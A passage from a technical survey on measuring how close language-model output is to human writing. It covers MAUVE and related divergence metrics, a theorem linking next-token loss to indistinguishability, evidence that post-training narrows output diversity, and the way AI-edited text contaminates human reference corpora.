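| GPT-2 embedding (the default) | 0.857 |
| Average of GloVe word embeddings | 0.928 |
| Shared three-token phrases | 0.500 |
| Shared sequences of five tokens, gaps allowed | 0.286 |

GloVe, which predates transformers, gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. The two methods without learned embeddings did much worse, which supports Pillutla and colleagues' view that the embeddings matter most. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because they saved computing time by using only 800 texts for the phrase method and 200 for the one with gaps, compared with 5,000 for the default. Smaller samples make scores noisier, which lowers the worst-case correlation.

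Clusters did help in one experiment by Pillutla and colleagues. They used the optimal transport cost, which measures how far one set of embeddings has to move to match another. When they computed this cost directly on the embeddings, GPT-2's text appeared to become more human as it got longer, the opposite of the true trend. Computing the cost on clusters instead gave the correct trend. They suggest that clustering may smooth the estimate, but they leave the question open.

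### Human text without its articles

Pimentel and colleagues tested which features of a text affect the score by comparing a reference set of 2,500 human-written web pages with another 2,500 that they had damaged in five ways.

| Alteration | Effect on the cluster-based scores |
|---|---|
| Remove "a", "an" and "the" | Almost none |
| Cut each text to a third of its length | Larger than removing articles |
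| Swap the first halves of texts at random | Clearly worse |
| Remove common function words such as "that" and "so" | Far worse |
| Shuffle all the words in each text | Far worse |

Text with its articles removed scored better than GPT-2 XL's output on all five divergences. Yet a reader would notice the missing articles within a sentence or two. A detector that only counted the word "the" would separate the altered pages from normal ones almost perfectly, so the total variation distance between the two distributions must be close to 1. The results for shuffled words and swapped halves are more encouraging, because they suggest that the embeddings reflect grammar and, to some extent, coherence.

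All five divergences put the altered texts in the same order, which is further evidence that the choice of formula hardly matters.

Pimentel and colleagues also tested what they could predict about a text from its cluster alone. With clusters built from ordinary web pages, they could usually tell whether a Yelp review was positive or negative, at least when there were many clusters. They couldn't reliably tell which of 46 HuffPost writers had written an article, or which of 20 topics a newsgroup post was about. They could do both with reasonable accuracy after building the clusters from the articles or posts themselves. So the embeddings contain information about style and topic, but k-means clusters reflect it only when style or topic is among the main ways the texts differ. A distinctive but subtle style might therefore lower a model's score very little.

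A metric can agree with human ratings and still ignore word order. MAUVE with GloVe embeddings gives a collection of texts the same score when the words in each text are shuffled, because it represents each text by the average of its word embeddings, which doesn't depend on their order. Pillutla and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment. Yet MAUVE agreed with human ratings at least as well with GloVe embeddings as with GPT-2's. None of the eight settings that people rated included shuffled text, so the ratings couldn't reveal the problem.

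### Four winners on one benchmark

The most recent large comparison is in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*. Franca and Tong scored twelve trained text generators, eleven of them diffusion models, on 1,024 texts each. The texts imitated OpenWebText pages. They also tested several generators on shorter texts imitating the news sentences in LM1B. Here are the winners on six distribution-level metrics:

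| Metric | What it compares | Best on OpenWebText | Best on LM1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | GPT-2 Large embeddings, in clusters | Autoregressive baseline | Duo |
| Fréchet distance | GPT-2 Large embeddings, as bell curves | RePlaid | Duo |
| Gradient moment | How the texts would change GPT-2 if it trained on them | Plaid | MDLM |
| Energy distance | Hand-designed features of names and discourse | LangFlow | Duo |
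| Maximum mean discrepancy | Sequences of three to five characters | RePlaid | LangFlow |
| Coding divergence | How well each source's text compresses the other's | Plaid | RDLM |

On each dataset, four models rank first on at least one metric, so a developer who chose the metric after seeing the results could claim first place for any of them. On OpenWebText, for example, Plaid ranks first on gradient moment and coding divergence but seventh on maximum mean discrepancy and ninth on Fréchet distance.

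On OpenWebText, all six metrics rank FLM, FMLM and CoBit-M as the three worst models. The metrics can separate models that differ a lot, but they don't establish which of several good models is closest to human text.

To find the source of the disagreement, Franca and Tong tested every combination of four formulas and five embedding models. With the embedding model fixed, the formulas ranked the generators almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 1.00 and an average of 0.97. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the 16 generators included four untrained ones that string together common tokens or phrases and are easy to place last. But even if those four always came last and all the disagreement was among the trained models, the average correlation for the trained models would still be about 0.93. Changing the embedding model moved several generators a long way in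 the ranking, with ELF-M going from second place to ninth.

Scores also depend on how an evaluator processes the embeddings. MAUVE and the Fréchet distance both use GPT-2 Large in the table above, but Plaid ranks second on one and ninth on the other. In the crossed experiment, Franca and Tong first reduced every embedding to 128 numbers on a common scale. They didn't do this for the Fréchet distance in the main comparison, where 1,024 texts are too few to estimate the shape of a bell curve in a thousand or more dimensions.

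Earlier evidence suggested that the choice of embedding made little difference. Pillutla and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.993 between MAUVE scores from GPT-2 and GloVe embeddings, and 0.962 between those from GPT-2 and RoBERTa. But they were ranking four sizes of one model with different decoding methods, including greedy decoding, which scores close to zero. Almost any reasonable embedding would get most of that ranking right. The rankings differed on some close comparisons, which are what developers usually need a metric for. With RoBERTa embeddings, a different nucleus cutoff scored highest for GPT-2 Large, and the scores under plain sampling did not reproduce the order of the four model sizes.

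An embedding model might also bias scores towards text from its own model family. Pillutla and colleagues tested for this by scoring news articles from GPT-2 and from Grover, a similar model built to write news, with embeddings from each. Grover's articles scored closer to real news with both sets of embeddings. This is some evidence against such a bias, but Grover had such a large advantage at this task that a moderate bias towards GPT-2 might not have changed the result.

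### A metric built from a compression program

Coding divergence, the last metric in the table, avoids embeddings altogether. Franca and Tong estimate KL divergence directly as extra storage space, in five steps:

1. Divide the 1,024 human texts and the 1,024 model texts into halves.
2. Fit one copy of a compression program to half of the human texts and another copy to half of the model's texts, then freeze both.
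3. Compress the unused human texts with both copies. The extra bits per byte that the copy fitted to the model's text needs are the coverage mismatch.
4. Compress the unused model texts with both copies. The extra bits per byte that the copy fitted to human text needs are the fidelity mismatch.
5. Average the two.

Freezing matters because compression programs normally keep adapting to the text they process. Without freezing, the two copies would adapt to the test texts, and the difference between them would shrink.

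Reporting the two directions separately shows which error a model makes, which a single MAUVE score can't do. Plaid's two mismatches are similar, at 0.085 bits per byte for coverage and 0.075 for fidelity. ELF-M's coverage mismatch is 0.181, while its fidelity mismatch is 0.050. A program fitted to human writing predicts ELF-M's text well, but a program fitted to ELF-M's text predicts much of human writing poorly. Franca and Tong take this as a sign that ELF-M leaves out part of what people write.

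The program predicts each bit from at most the 20 bits before it, or two and a half characters of English. The metric can therefore detect what ELF-M leaves out only through letter patterns, and can't show whether it also leaves out subjects or kinds of story. Mirror-5000, the untrained generator that draws common tokens at random and then repeats them, scores 0.479, while CoBit-M, a trained model, scores 0.456. The short memory probably explains why random words score so close to sentences, since random English words contain mostly normal letter patterns. A longer memory wouldn't easily fix this, because 512 texts are too few to show what usually follows most longer sequences.

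### Why report several scores?

The lower bound for clusters also holds for embeddings, letter patterns, counts of names or any other summary of a text, as long as the measure is KL divergence or a related divergence. Two distributions can therefore be close on one summary and still differ in ways that summary doesn't preserve. Comparing them on more varied kinds of summaries leaves fewer differences undetected.

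Franca and Tong recommend reporting MAUVE, gradient moment, energy distance and coding divergence together. To assess the quality of individual texts, they add ratings from a language model acting as a judge, along with checks on how varied the output is. Reporting all the scores makes it harder to hide a bad result, but the scores can conflict, and Franca and Tong don't say how to decide between two models when that happens.

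They also propose requiring any new metric to rank deliberately constructed nonsense last. Two of the six metrics in their own comparison fail this test. On OpenWebText, the Fréchet distance ranks Mirror-5000 and Phrase bank-5000, which strings together common phrases, ahead of the trained model CoBit-M. On LM1B, the maximum mean discrepancy for Mirror-5000 is 0.407, better than for every trained model except LangFlow (Duo's is 0.484). This version of maximum mean discrepancy compares short sequences of characters, so it scores random common words as fairly normal. MAUVE, by contrast, gives Mirror 0.004, the lowest possible score, and Duo 0.786.

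A metric can miss kinds of nonsense that its designer didn't anticipate. *Kathleen Writes* (Fountzoulas, 2026) describes Form Distance, a metric for very small language models that uses surface statistics such as vocabulary richness and repetition. It measures how far a model's text lies from 400 human passages, on a scale where human text scores 1. The first version, which used eight statistics, gave exactly 1.00 to text sampled at a high temperature from a model with three million parameters, but a human reader called the same text word salad. The model was producing three-word sequences that nobody writes, and none of the eight statistics measured that. Fountzoulas added a ninth that did, and the score rose to 1.52. The study is small, but it shows why an evaluator should read some of the winning model's output before trusting its score.

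### How many texts, how long, and in what language?

Franca and Tong recomputed MAUVE with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 texts from each source. Every trained generator scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and the gap between the best and worst on OpenWebText narrowed from 0.62 to 0.36. A model can therefore appear to improve just because its developer tested it on fewer texts. The OpenWebText rankings from the smallest and largest samples had a correlation of 0.81, and Duo fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew. On the short LM1B sentences, the ranking barely changed.

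Distribution-level scores also miss anything that comes after the point where texts are cut off. The OpenWebText samples were up to 1,024 tokens long, but MAUVE used only the first 512 in this comparison. Mirror copies its first 512 tokens into the second half, so the copying could not affect its score. It scored badly only because the first half was already nonsense. A model that wrote 512 good tokens and then repeated them would get the same score as if it had continued with new text. Pimentel and colleagues also cut texts off at 512 tokens. Evaluators can raise the limit, and the MAUVE paper used texts of up to 1,024 tokens, but that is still only about 750 words.

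Within the limit, the score also depends on how the evaluator computes the embedding. Pimentel and colleagues normally used the one GPT-2 produces at the final token, so an error near the beginning affects the score only if it changes that embedding. They also tried averaging the embeddings of all the tokens, which gives each part of the text a more direct influence on the score.

All these tests used English, which Pimentel and colleagues list as a limitation. This could matter a great deal for a metric that depends on an embedding model. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, so its embeddings are likely to preserve less information about texts in other languages. It also splits many other scripts into more tokens, so a 512-token limit would cover less of each text. The result for articles can't carry over to Russian, which has none, and an embedding may not be equally insensitive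 to missing case endings.

### Does a test on GPT-2 carry over?

The evidence that MAUVE agrees with people comes from eight settings of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The settings that people preferred were mostly also the ones whose output as a whole was closest to human writing. Nucleus sampling removed the strange words that readers disliked and, as measured by MAUVE, also brought the distribution closer to the human one. Evaluators can't assume that human preference and closeness to the human distribution go together in other models.

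In newer ratings from Franca and Tong, nine people made 300 comparisons between the openings of texts from the twelve trained generators and from real web pages. Calculated from their published figures, the rank correlation with the human ratings is about 0.39 for MAUVE and about 0.66 for generative perplexity, where lower counts as better. MAUVE did better than perplexity on the earlier GPT-2 settings, although that comparison scored perplexity by its closeness to the human value. With only twelve models and fewer than 50 comparisons for each, the new difference could be due to chance.

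Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that MAUVE is the worse metric, because the raters saw only 35 words at a time, which is enough to judge fluency but not variety. CoBit-M has the best generative perplexity of the twelve, but people ranked it ninth. It comes last on MAUVE, as it probably should, because its texts are so similar to one another. Pillutla and colleagues discuss a similar case from 2022, in which readers preferred text from contrastive search to text from nucleus sampling, but MAUVE ranked nucleus sampling higher. They attribute MAUVE's ranking to a coverage error in contrastive search, which always picks from fewer than ten likely tokens and so misses the surprising words that people occasionally use. A metric meant to register errors that readers can't see should sometimes disagree with readers.

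A better test is to introduce a known error and check whether the score gets worse. Pimentel and colleagues did this, but their alterations, such as dropped articles and shuffled words, are faults that current models rarely show. They suggest that a score's insensitivity to such surface features may even be an advantage with strong models, because the score can then reflect coherence. However, practised readers and detectors often recognise newer models by small habits of vocabulary, structure and naming, and the experiment with HuffPost writers suggests that clusters can miss a subtle style.

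None of these studies tested a current chat model. They tested GPT-2, Grover, research models that mostly use diffusion, and the tiny models in Fountzoulas's study. An evaluator could run the missing experiment fairly easily by taking several thousand recent human articles, renaming the people they quote so that 63% of the articles mention an Emily or a Sarah, the same share as in GPT-4o's articles, and checking whether the MAUVE score changes.

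## Does training bring a model's text closer to human text?

Pretraining brings a model's text closer to human text. In this first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text. A 2025 theorem shows that this can in principle remove every difference that a judge of limited size could find. Developers then train this base model on instructions and human preferences to turn it into an assistant. In most measurements, this second stage moves the model's text away from human text again, mainly by making it less varied.

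### Turning a judge into a better model

Cao and Vempala (2025) proved in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that, under certain conditions, lowering a model's loss makes whole passages of its text convincing. This isn't obvious, because training rewards the model for predicting one token at a time. Their main idea is that anything a judge could use to tell the model's text from the training text could also be used to improve the model's predictions.

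The judge here is a distinguisher, a program that reads the beginning of a training document and the next k tokens, and either flags those tokens or doesn't. The tokens are either the real continuation or one by the model. The distinguisher's advantage, averaged over all positions in the documents, is

$$\alpha=\text{share of model continuations flagged}-\text{share of real continuations flagged}$$

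Given a distinguisher with advantage α, Cao and Vempala build a better model in two steps:

1. Cut each document of n tokens into blocks of k tokens. There are k possible places to start cutting, and for at least one of them the average advantage over the blocks is α or more.
2. For each block, multiply the old model's probability for every flagged continuation by e^(−α), which is less than 1. Then divide all the probabilities by their new total, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.

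Suppose the distinguisher flags a share u of the model's continuations and a smaller share v of the real ones. The log-probability of a real block then rises on average by

$$-\alpha v-\log Z\;\ge\;\alpha(u-v)-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}u\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2}$$

The first inequality holds because −log Z is at least 1 − Z, and e^(−α) is at most 1 − α + α²/2. The second holds because u − v is at least α and u is at most 1. Each document has at least n/2k blocks, so the KL divergence from the training distribution to the model falls by at least α²n/4k.

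For example, if a distinguisher flags 30% of the model's continuations and 10% of the real ones, α is 0.2. After the reweighting, it flags 26% of the model's continuations, and the average log-probability of a real block rises by 0.036, more than the guaranteed 0.02.

A developer can use this result without finding the distinguisher. The improved model consists of the old model, the distinguisher and some bookkeeping, so it is only modestly larger than the old one. The developer can therefore train one network to the lowest loss possible at its size, then do the same with a slightly larger one. If some distinguisher had an advantage of more than ε over the first network, the second network's loss per token would be lower by more than ε²/4k, so a smaller drop shows that no such distinguisher exists. Loss can't go below zero, so large drops can't continue forever as networks grow. If the developer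 picks the starting size at random from a wide enough range, the drop between the two networks will be small enough at least 90% of the time.

### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed set of memory values. The argument that compares two sizes would work for any family of models in which the reweighted model is only modestly larger, but Cao and Vempala construct that model only for recurrent networks.

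The assumption that training finds the lowest loss is harder to meet. With an advantage of 0.2 over 50 tokens, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.0002 per token, which would lower a test perplexity of 12.38 by about 0.0025. If a network's loss stays 0.0002 per token above the lowest possible value, a distinguisher could still have this advantage. Cao and Vempala also give a limit on the advantage, √(k·KL/2n), that needs no assumption about training. If a model's perplexity is just 1% above the lowest possible value, this limit allows an advantage of up to 0.5 over 50 tokens.

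The network's running time may also have to grow exponentially with k, because the reweighting has to consider every possible continuation. For some texts this is probably unavoidable. For example, if the training documents consist of large numbers followed by their prime factors, a small program can check the factors by multiplying them, but no known method can find them quickly. How much training data the procedure needs is an open question.

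The guarantee applies only to distinguishers of limited size that see k new tokens. Each test starts from a real document, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model that has drifted off topic over several pages of its own text. An advantage below ε in one passage can still add up over many passages from the same source.

Finally, the theorem compares the training data with text sampled from the model's unchanged probabilities. It does not cover text from nucleus sampling, or from a model trained further towards a different goal.

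### Why later training narrows the output

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same next-token loss on example answers. To the extent that the theorem applies, it predicts that the model will now imitate those examples, many of which come from other language models. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) credits Hamilton and Mimno with tracing one open model's stock story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

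Later stages use a reward, often learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Like any sample-level score, a reward is highest on average for a model that always gives the top-scoring answer, a problem that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls distribution collapse. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. With starting probabilities Q₀, reward r and penalty strength β, the best model is

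$$Q^*(y)\propto Q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With a weak penalty, this target can be close to collapse. Suppose the starting model writes two answers equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At β = 0.1, the odds for the first answer become 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that this kind of training can favour the majority's choice far more strongly than the population does.

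The preferences may also be biased towards familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour it. If familiarity adds w·log Q₀(y) to the reward, the formula raises Q₀ to the power 1 + w/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature for whole texts. In the four-sentence world, with w equal to β, a model that initially matched people would go from writing A 40% of the time to 57%. More preferences of the same kind wouldn't correct this bias.

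### Which stage removes the variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of diversity at each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

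| | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from the reasoning of just two other models and lost most of its diversity at once. Instruct learned from broader data and lost more during preference training. RL-Zero skipped both stages and used only reinforcement learning, with most of its versions trained on a single area such as mathematics or code. Its results show that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily destroy variety, but RL-Zero also gained little in creative writing. A language model acting as judge rated its stories better than the base model's only about half the time.

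Think and Instruct won more than 97% of the same comparisons, but their stories were much more alike. Sixteen stories from the base model were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, compared with 2.6 for the assistants. Think's vocabulary became more varied as the content of its stories converged, so counting distinct words alone would not have revealed the loss of variety in content.

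Some of the variety a model loses in training came from wrong answers, which can be wrong in many ways, so losing it does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

### Comparisons with people

If a post-trained model's text is less varied than its base model's, it hasn't necessarily moved away from human text, since the base model's text could have been too varied. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven open models directly with people, using a base and a post-trained version of each. The models had between 7 and 24 billion parameters and wrote the next message of a human participant in a conversation. For Reddit threads and two collections of chatbot conversations,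 the researchers generated 8,192 messages per model.

The larger base models had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on all three collections, and their post-trained versions scored substantially lower. Human messages were also about as predictable to the base models as their own messages, which would be expected if the models matched human text. The post-trained models' own messages were far more predictable to them than human messages were.

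In one conversation, a person playing a traveller had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When asked "how are you doing today?", the person and the base model both gave a short, friendly answer, while the post-trained model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Post-trained models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, depending on the model family, while people averaged 0.9.

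These results are good evidence that the base models are closer to people in this setting, but scores near 1 don't mean their text is indistinguishable from human text. Most chat messages are much shorter than the texts MAUVE needs, and clusters can hide large differences. The base models also weren't always closer, since the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B matched the human mix of conversational moves, such as asking and informing, about as well as the base version or better.

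Other studies mostly found the same. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how much less predictable human writing was than a model's continuation. Instruction tuning significantly widened this gap in 18 to 20 of 22 combinations of model family and dataset, depending on the measure. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that news articles from instruction-tuned models of 2025 had less varied vocabulary and grammar than those from older models, while human-written news had changed little.

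Post-training also leads models to overuse certain words and constructions. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study in which instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("closing the door behind her") two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Llama base models were closer to human text than the tuned versions were.

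### Do different assistants write the same things?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different assistants write similarly. If so, people who use different assistants may still produce similar text. They collected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. Among the 25 models they report in detail, answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

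Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2. That baseline is too low, because any two sensible metaphors about time will be more similar than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about equal to the lowest average similarity between any two models in the original study. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8, depending on how the team identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a decoding method meant to increase variety. A real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

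Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In data from 43 of the original models, 90% of the answers used a river. That is certainly concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often they do so today. (Schaeffer and colleagues tried, but suspected that most of their crowdworkers' answers came from language models.)

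*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) does support the idea of convergence. The researchers gave standard creativity tests to people and a wide range of models. Answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. One such test asks for words with meanings as different as possible. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that in one study, more than 90% of models included "ocean" in their answers.

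### Restoring variety

Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings on 15 models and 12 topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five spread the answers out in embedding space, and the most effective wordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that may be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts could make single ideas more novel while the models' ideas as a whole remained similar to one another.

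*Verbalized Sampling* describes a method of prompting a model to write several answers along with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested this method and found that it did about as well as simply asking for all possible answers, or worse.

But more variety doesn't always bring a model's text closer to human text. A prompt that tells a model to avoid the obvious metaphor could make it use the river less often than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) therefore compares how often two answers from the same source match. In the four-sentence world, two human texts match with probability 0.28, while the model that always writes A matches every time, so the ratio of the model's match rate to the human rate is 3.6. A ratio below 1 would mean the model is too varied.

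They tested four small post-trained models on questions from three large opinion surveys, giving each model a respondent's demographic group. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could make the results worse. On one survey, the ratio for the model that started near 1 rose to 2.2 before it recovered. On programming problems, two models began with too much variety and two with too little, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

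Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of KL(P|Q). This supports the theoretical case for next-token training, because a model that gets close enough to its target must also match its variety. The limit is useful for survey answers, where the divergence can be small. For an article of 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 1. The limit is then also 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

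Fine-tuning can help with longer answers too. In *GEMCo* (2026), a model trained on a publishable substitute for confidential counselling conversations had a MAUVE score of 0.907 against real counsellors' replies, compared with 0.254 for an off-the-shelf assistant. Some of this gain may come from length. When the same study divided real messages into a shorter and a longer half, the two halves scored only 0.060 against each other.

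A post-trained model can also keep the base model's variety if it only selects from what the base model writes. Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidate messages and a post-trained model choose one without changing it. The MAUVE scores were nearly the same as for the base model alone.

### When judges prefer the machine

Kang and colleagues discuss a well-known claim that language models pass the Turing test. The claim is based on an experiment in which judges took a GPT model for the human about 70% of the time. If the model had written exactly as people do, the figure would have been about 50%, so the judges could tell the two apart fairly well but attached the wrong labels.

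A model can get such a result by being less varied than people. Suppose a judge in the four-sentence world considers A the most human sentence, and compares one text from a person with one from a model that always writes A. The judge picks the model's text as the human one whenever the person wrote something else, which is 60% of the time, and half the time when both wrote A. The model therefore passes for human in 80% of comparisons.

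So a high pass rate doesn't support the claim that current models write indistinguishably from people, and a rate well above 50% is evidence against it. The best evidence that model text is close to human text comes from fairly small, open base models writing short messages. Most people use assistants, whose ordinary prose the best detectors almost always recognise. Repeating the comparison with the strongest commercial assistants would require their base versions, which the companies generally don't release.

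## Which human text should be the reference, and should a model match it?

Human text has no single distribution, so a score such as MAUVE measures how far a model's text is from whichever human collection the evaluator chose. People in different fields and countries write differently, and since late 2022 many have written with the help of language models. Matching human text is a sensible goal for a program that stands in for people, such as a simulated survey respondent. It suits an assistant less well, because people are often wrong and readers don't always prefer the more human text.

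### Human text can be far from human text

Pillutla and colleagues compared each model with a specific kind of human writing: GPT-2 with web pages, Grover with news articles, and a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories with other short stories. The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of model. In the study of counselling conversations, the MAUVE score between the shorter and longer halves of the real messages was lower than the score between an off-the-shelf assistant's replies and real ones.

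A reference that pools several groups may not describe any of them. Suppose half the texts in the four-sentence world come from northerners, who write A 60% of the time and B 40%. The other half come from southerners, who write A 20% of the time and C and D 40% each. Together they write A with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2, as before. But each group has a total variation distance of 0.4 from the pool, twice that of the model that writes gibberish one time in five. A model that matched the pool perfectly would therefore be 0.4 away from each group, and would imitate a southerner poorly.

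### A benchmark for each country and field

Pooling also distorts estimates of how much text is machine-written. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao applied the mixture method, which estimates a collection's machine share from word frequencies, to English-language journal abstracts. They divided the abstracts by 18 countries or regions and 13 fields, making 234 groups. For each group, the human reference was up to 2,000 abstracts from 2020, and the machine reference was the same abstracts rewritten by GPT-4o mini. They then estimated each group's machine share twice, first with word rates from all the groups combined and then with rates from that group alone.

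The estimates for 2021, before ChatGPT, should all be close to zero:

| | Pooled benchmark | Separate benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 4.4% | 4–5% |
| Standard deviation across groups | 5.2 points | 1.6 points |

The pooled benchmark gave an average of about 9% for the United States and at most 1% for Russia. By field, it gave 17% for economics and management but less than 1% for mathematics. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that economists used AI at least 17 times as much as mathematicians a year before ChatGPT came out. Separate benchmarks remove most of the differences between groups, but they still label 4% to 5% of human text as machine-written on average.

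For papers from 2025, the pooled benchmark overestimated AI use most in English-speaking countries and in fields such as economics, psychology and computer science. It underestimated AI use in Russia, Brazil and Japan, and in mathematics and biomedicine. These errors are relative to the average gap between the two benchmarks, which Wu and Yao subtracted before comparing groups. The results therefore show how the pooled benchmark's error varies between groups, but not whether it overestimates AI use overall.

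Comparisons between fields need a baseline for each field. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024, compared with up to 9% in mathematics. A baseline pooled across fields would exaggerate the gap between computer science and mathematics.

### Old human text goes out of date

An evaluator can avoid AI-edited text by using only writing from before ChatGPT, but human writing changes even without AI. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg measured this by pretending that 2010 was the last year with reliably human text. With a 2010 reference, the mixture method classed 2.3% of human sentences from 2010 abstracts as machine-written, but 15.1% of those from 2020. A trained classifier correctly classed 85.9% of the human sentences from 2010 as human, but 73.4% of those from 2020.

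Outdated references may already be inflating estimates of AI use. When Ren and colleagues trained ordinary detectors on text from 2020, the detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as that from a method that also learned from unlabelled recent abstracts. Pangram's estimate was close to the lower one.

A collection from 2021 also has nothing about later events, so a model's writing about 2026 will differ from it in subject as well as style. Evaluators can keep the subjects similar by having the model continue the openings of the old texts. But a recent model has probably seen many of those texts in training and may partly reproduce them.

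### New human text contains AI writing

Recent writing covers current subjects, but much of it is no longer purely human. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that the detector Pangram classed at least one 300-word passage as AI-written in almost 50% of recent economics preprints, compared with almost none in 2022.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, looked at the style of 638,937 preprints from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They fitted a trend to the earlier abstracts and measured how much it changed after the release. On a standard readability formula, the difficulty of abstracts of AI papers began to rise by an extra 0.54 school grades a year, and that of medical abstracts by an extra 0.17, mostly because the words got longer. In the AI papers' abstracts, words like "the" and "a"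 inside prepositional phrases also fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per 1,000 words. That drop might barely affect a MAUVE score, since deleting every "the", "a" and "an" from human web pages had almost no effect on scores based on clusters.

The timing suggests that language models played a part. When Hubarava and Ineichen tried other dates as the turning point for 20 trends, November 2022 gave the largest change for 19 of them. But they don't claim that AI caused the changes, because translation software, editorial practice and fashion could have contributed. Authors may also pick up the new style from papers they read, in which case even text written without any AI would drift towards the models. (Hubarava and Ineichen used AI assistants to revise their own paper.)

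TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* describes a study of 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026 by Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist. After late 2022, words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience, but barely changed in mathematics. Mıhcı argues that once disguised AI text appears under a person's name, developers will use it as an example of human writing, creating a loop in which new models learn AI style as if it were human. Detectors may then also flag people who write in an ordinary modern style.

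The word counts show that the vocabulary has spread, which agrees with the larger study by Hubarava and Ineichen. The counts don't show that any detector or model has changed as a result. Mıhcı founded the company HumanizeMy.ai, so independent confirmation would be useful.

### What a contaminated reference does to a score

Suppose a share α of the supposedly human texts actually comes from the model under test. The reference is then P′ = (1 − α)P + αQ, and the distances become

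$$TV(P',Q)=(1-\alpha)\,TV(P,Q)\qquad TV(P',P)=\alpha\,TV(P,Q)$$

When α is 0.25, the distance for the model that always writes A falls from 0.6 to 0.45, although the model hasn't changed. A model that writes exactly as people do has a distance of 0.15 instead of zero. If α is above 0.5, the collapsed model scores better than the perfect one.

Some collections may contain that much AI-assisted text, based on Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for the discussion sections of biomedical papers. But the effect on scores should be smaller than the formula gives, because the assistance comes from many different models and much of the wording is still the author's.

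AI editing can also change a text's content and meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had language models revise essays from 2021 in response to human-written feedback, and found large changes in both. In their experiment with human writers, heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. A collection of AI-edited essays might therefore be a poor record of people's opinions as well as their style.

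Researchers could pay people to write new text under supervision. This is expensive, and Ren and colleagues point out that paid writing differs from what people write for their own reasons.

### When matching people is the point

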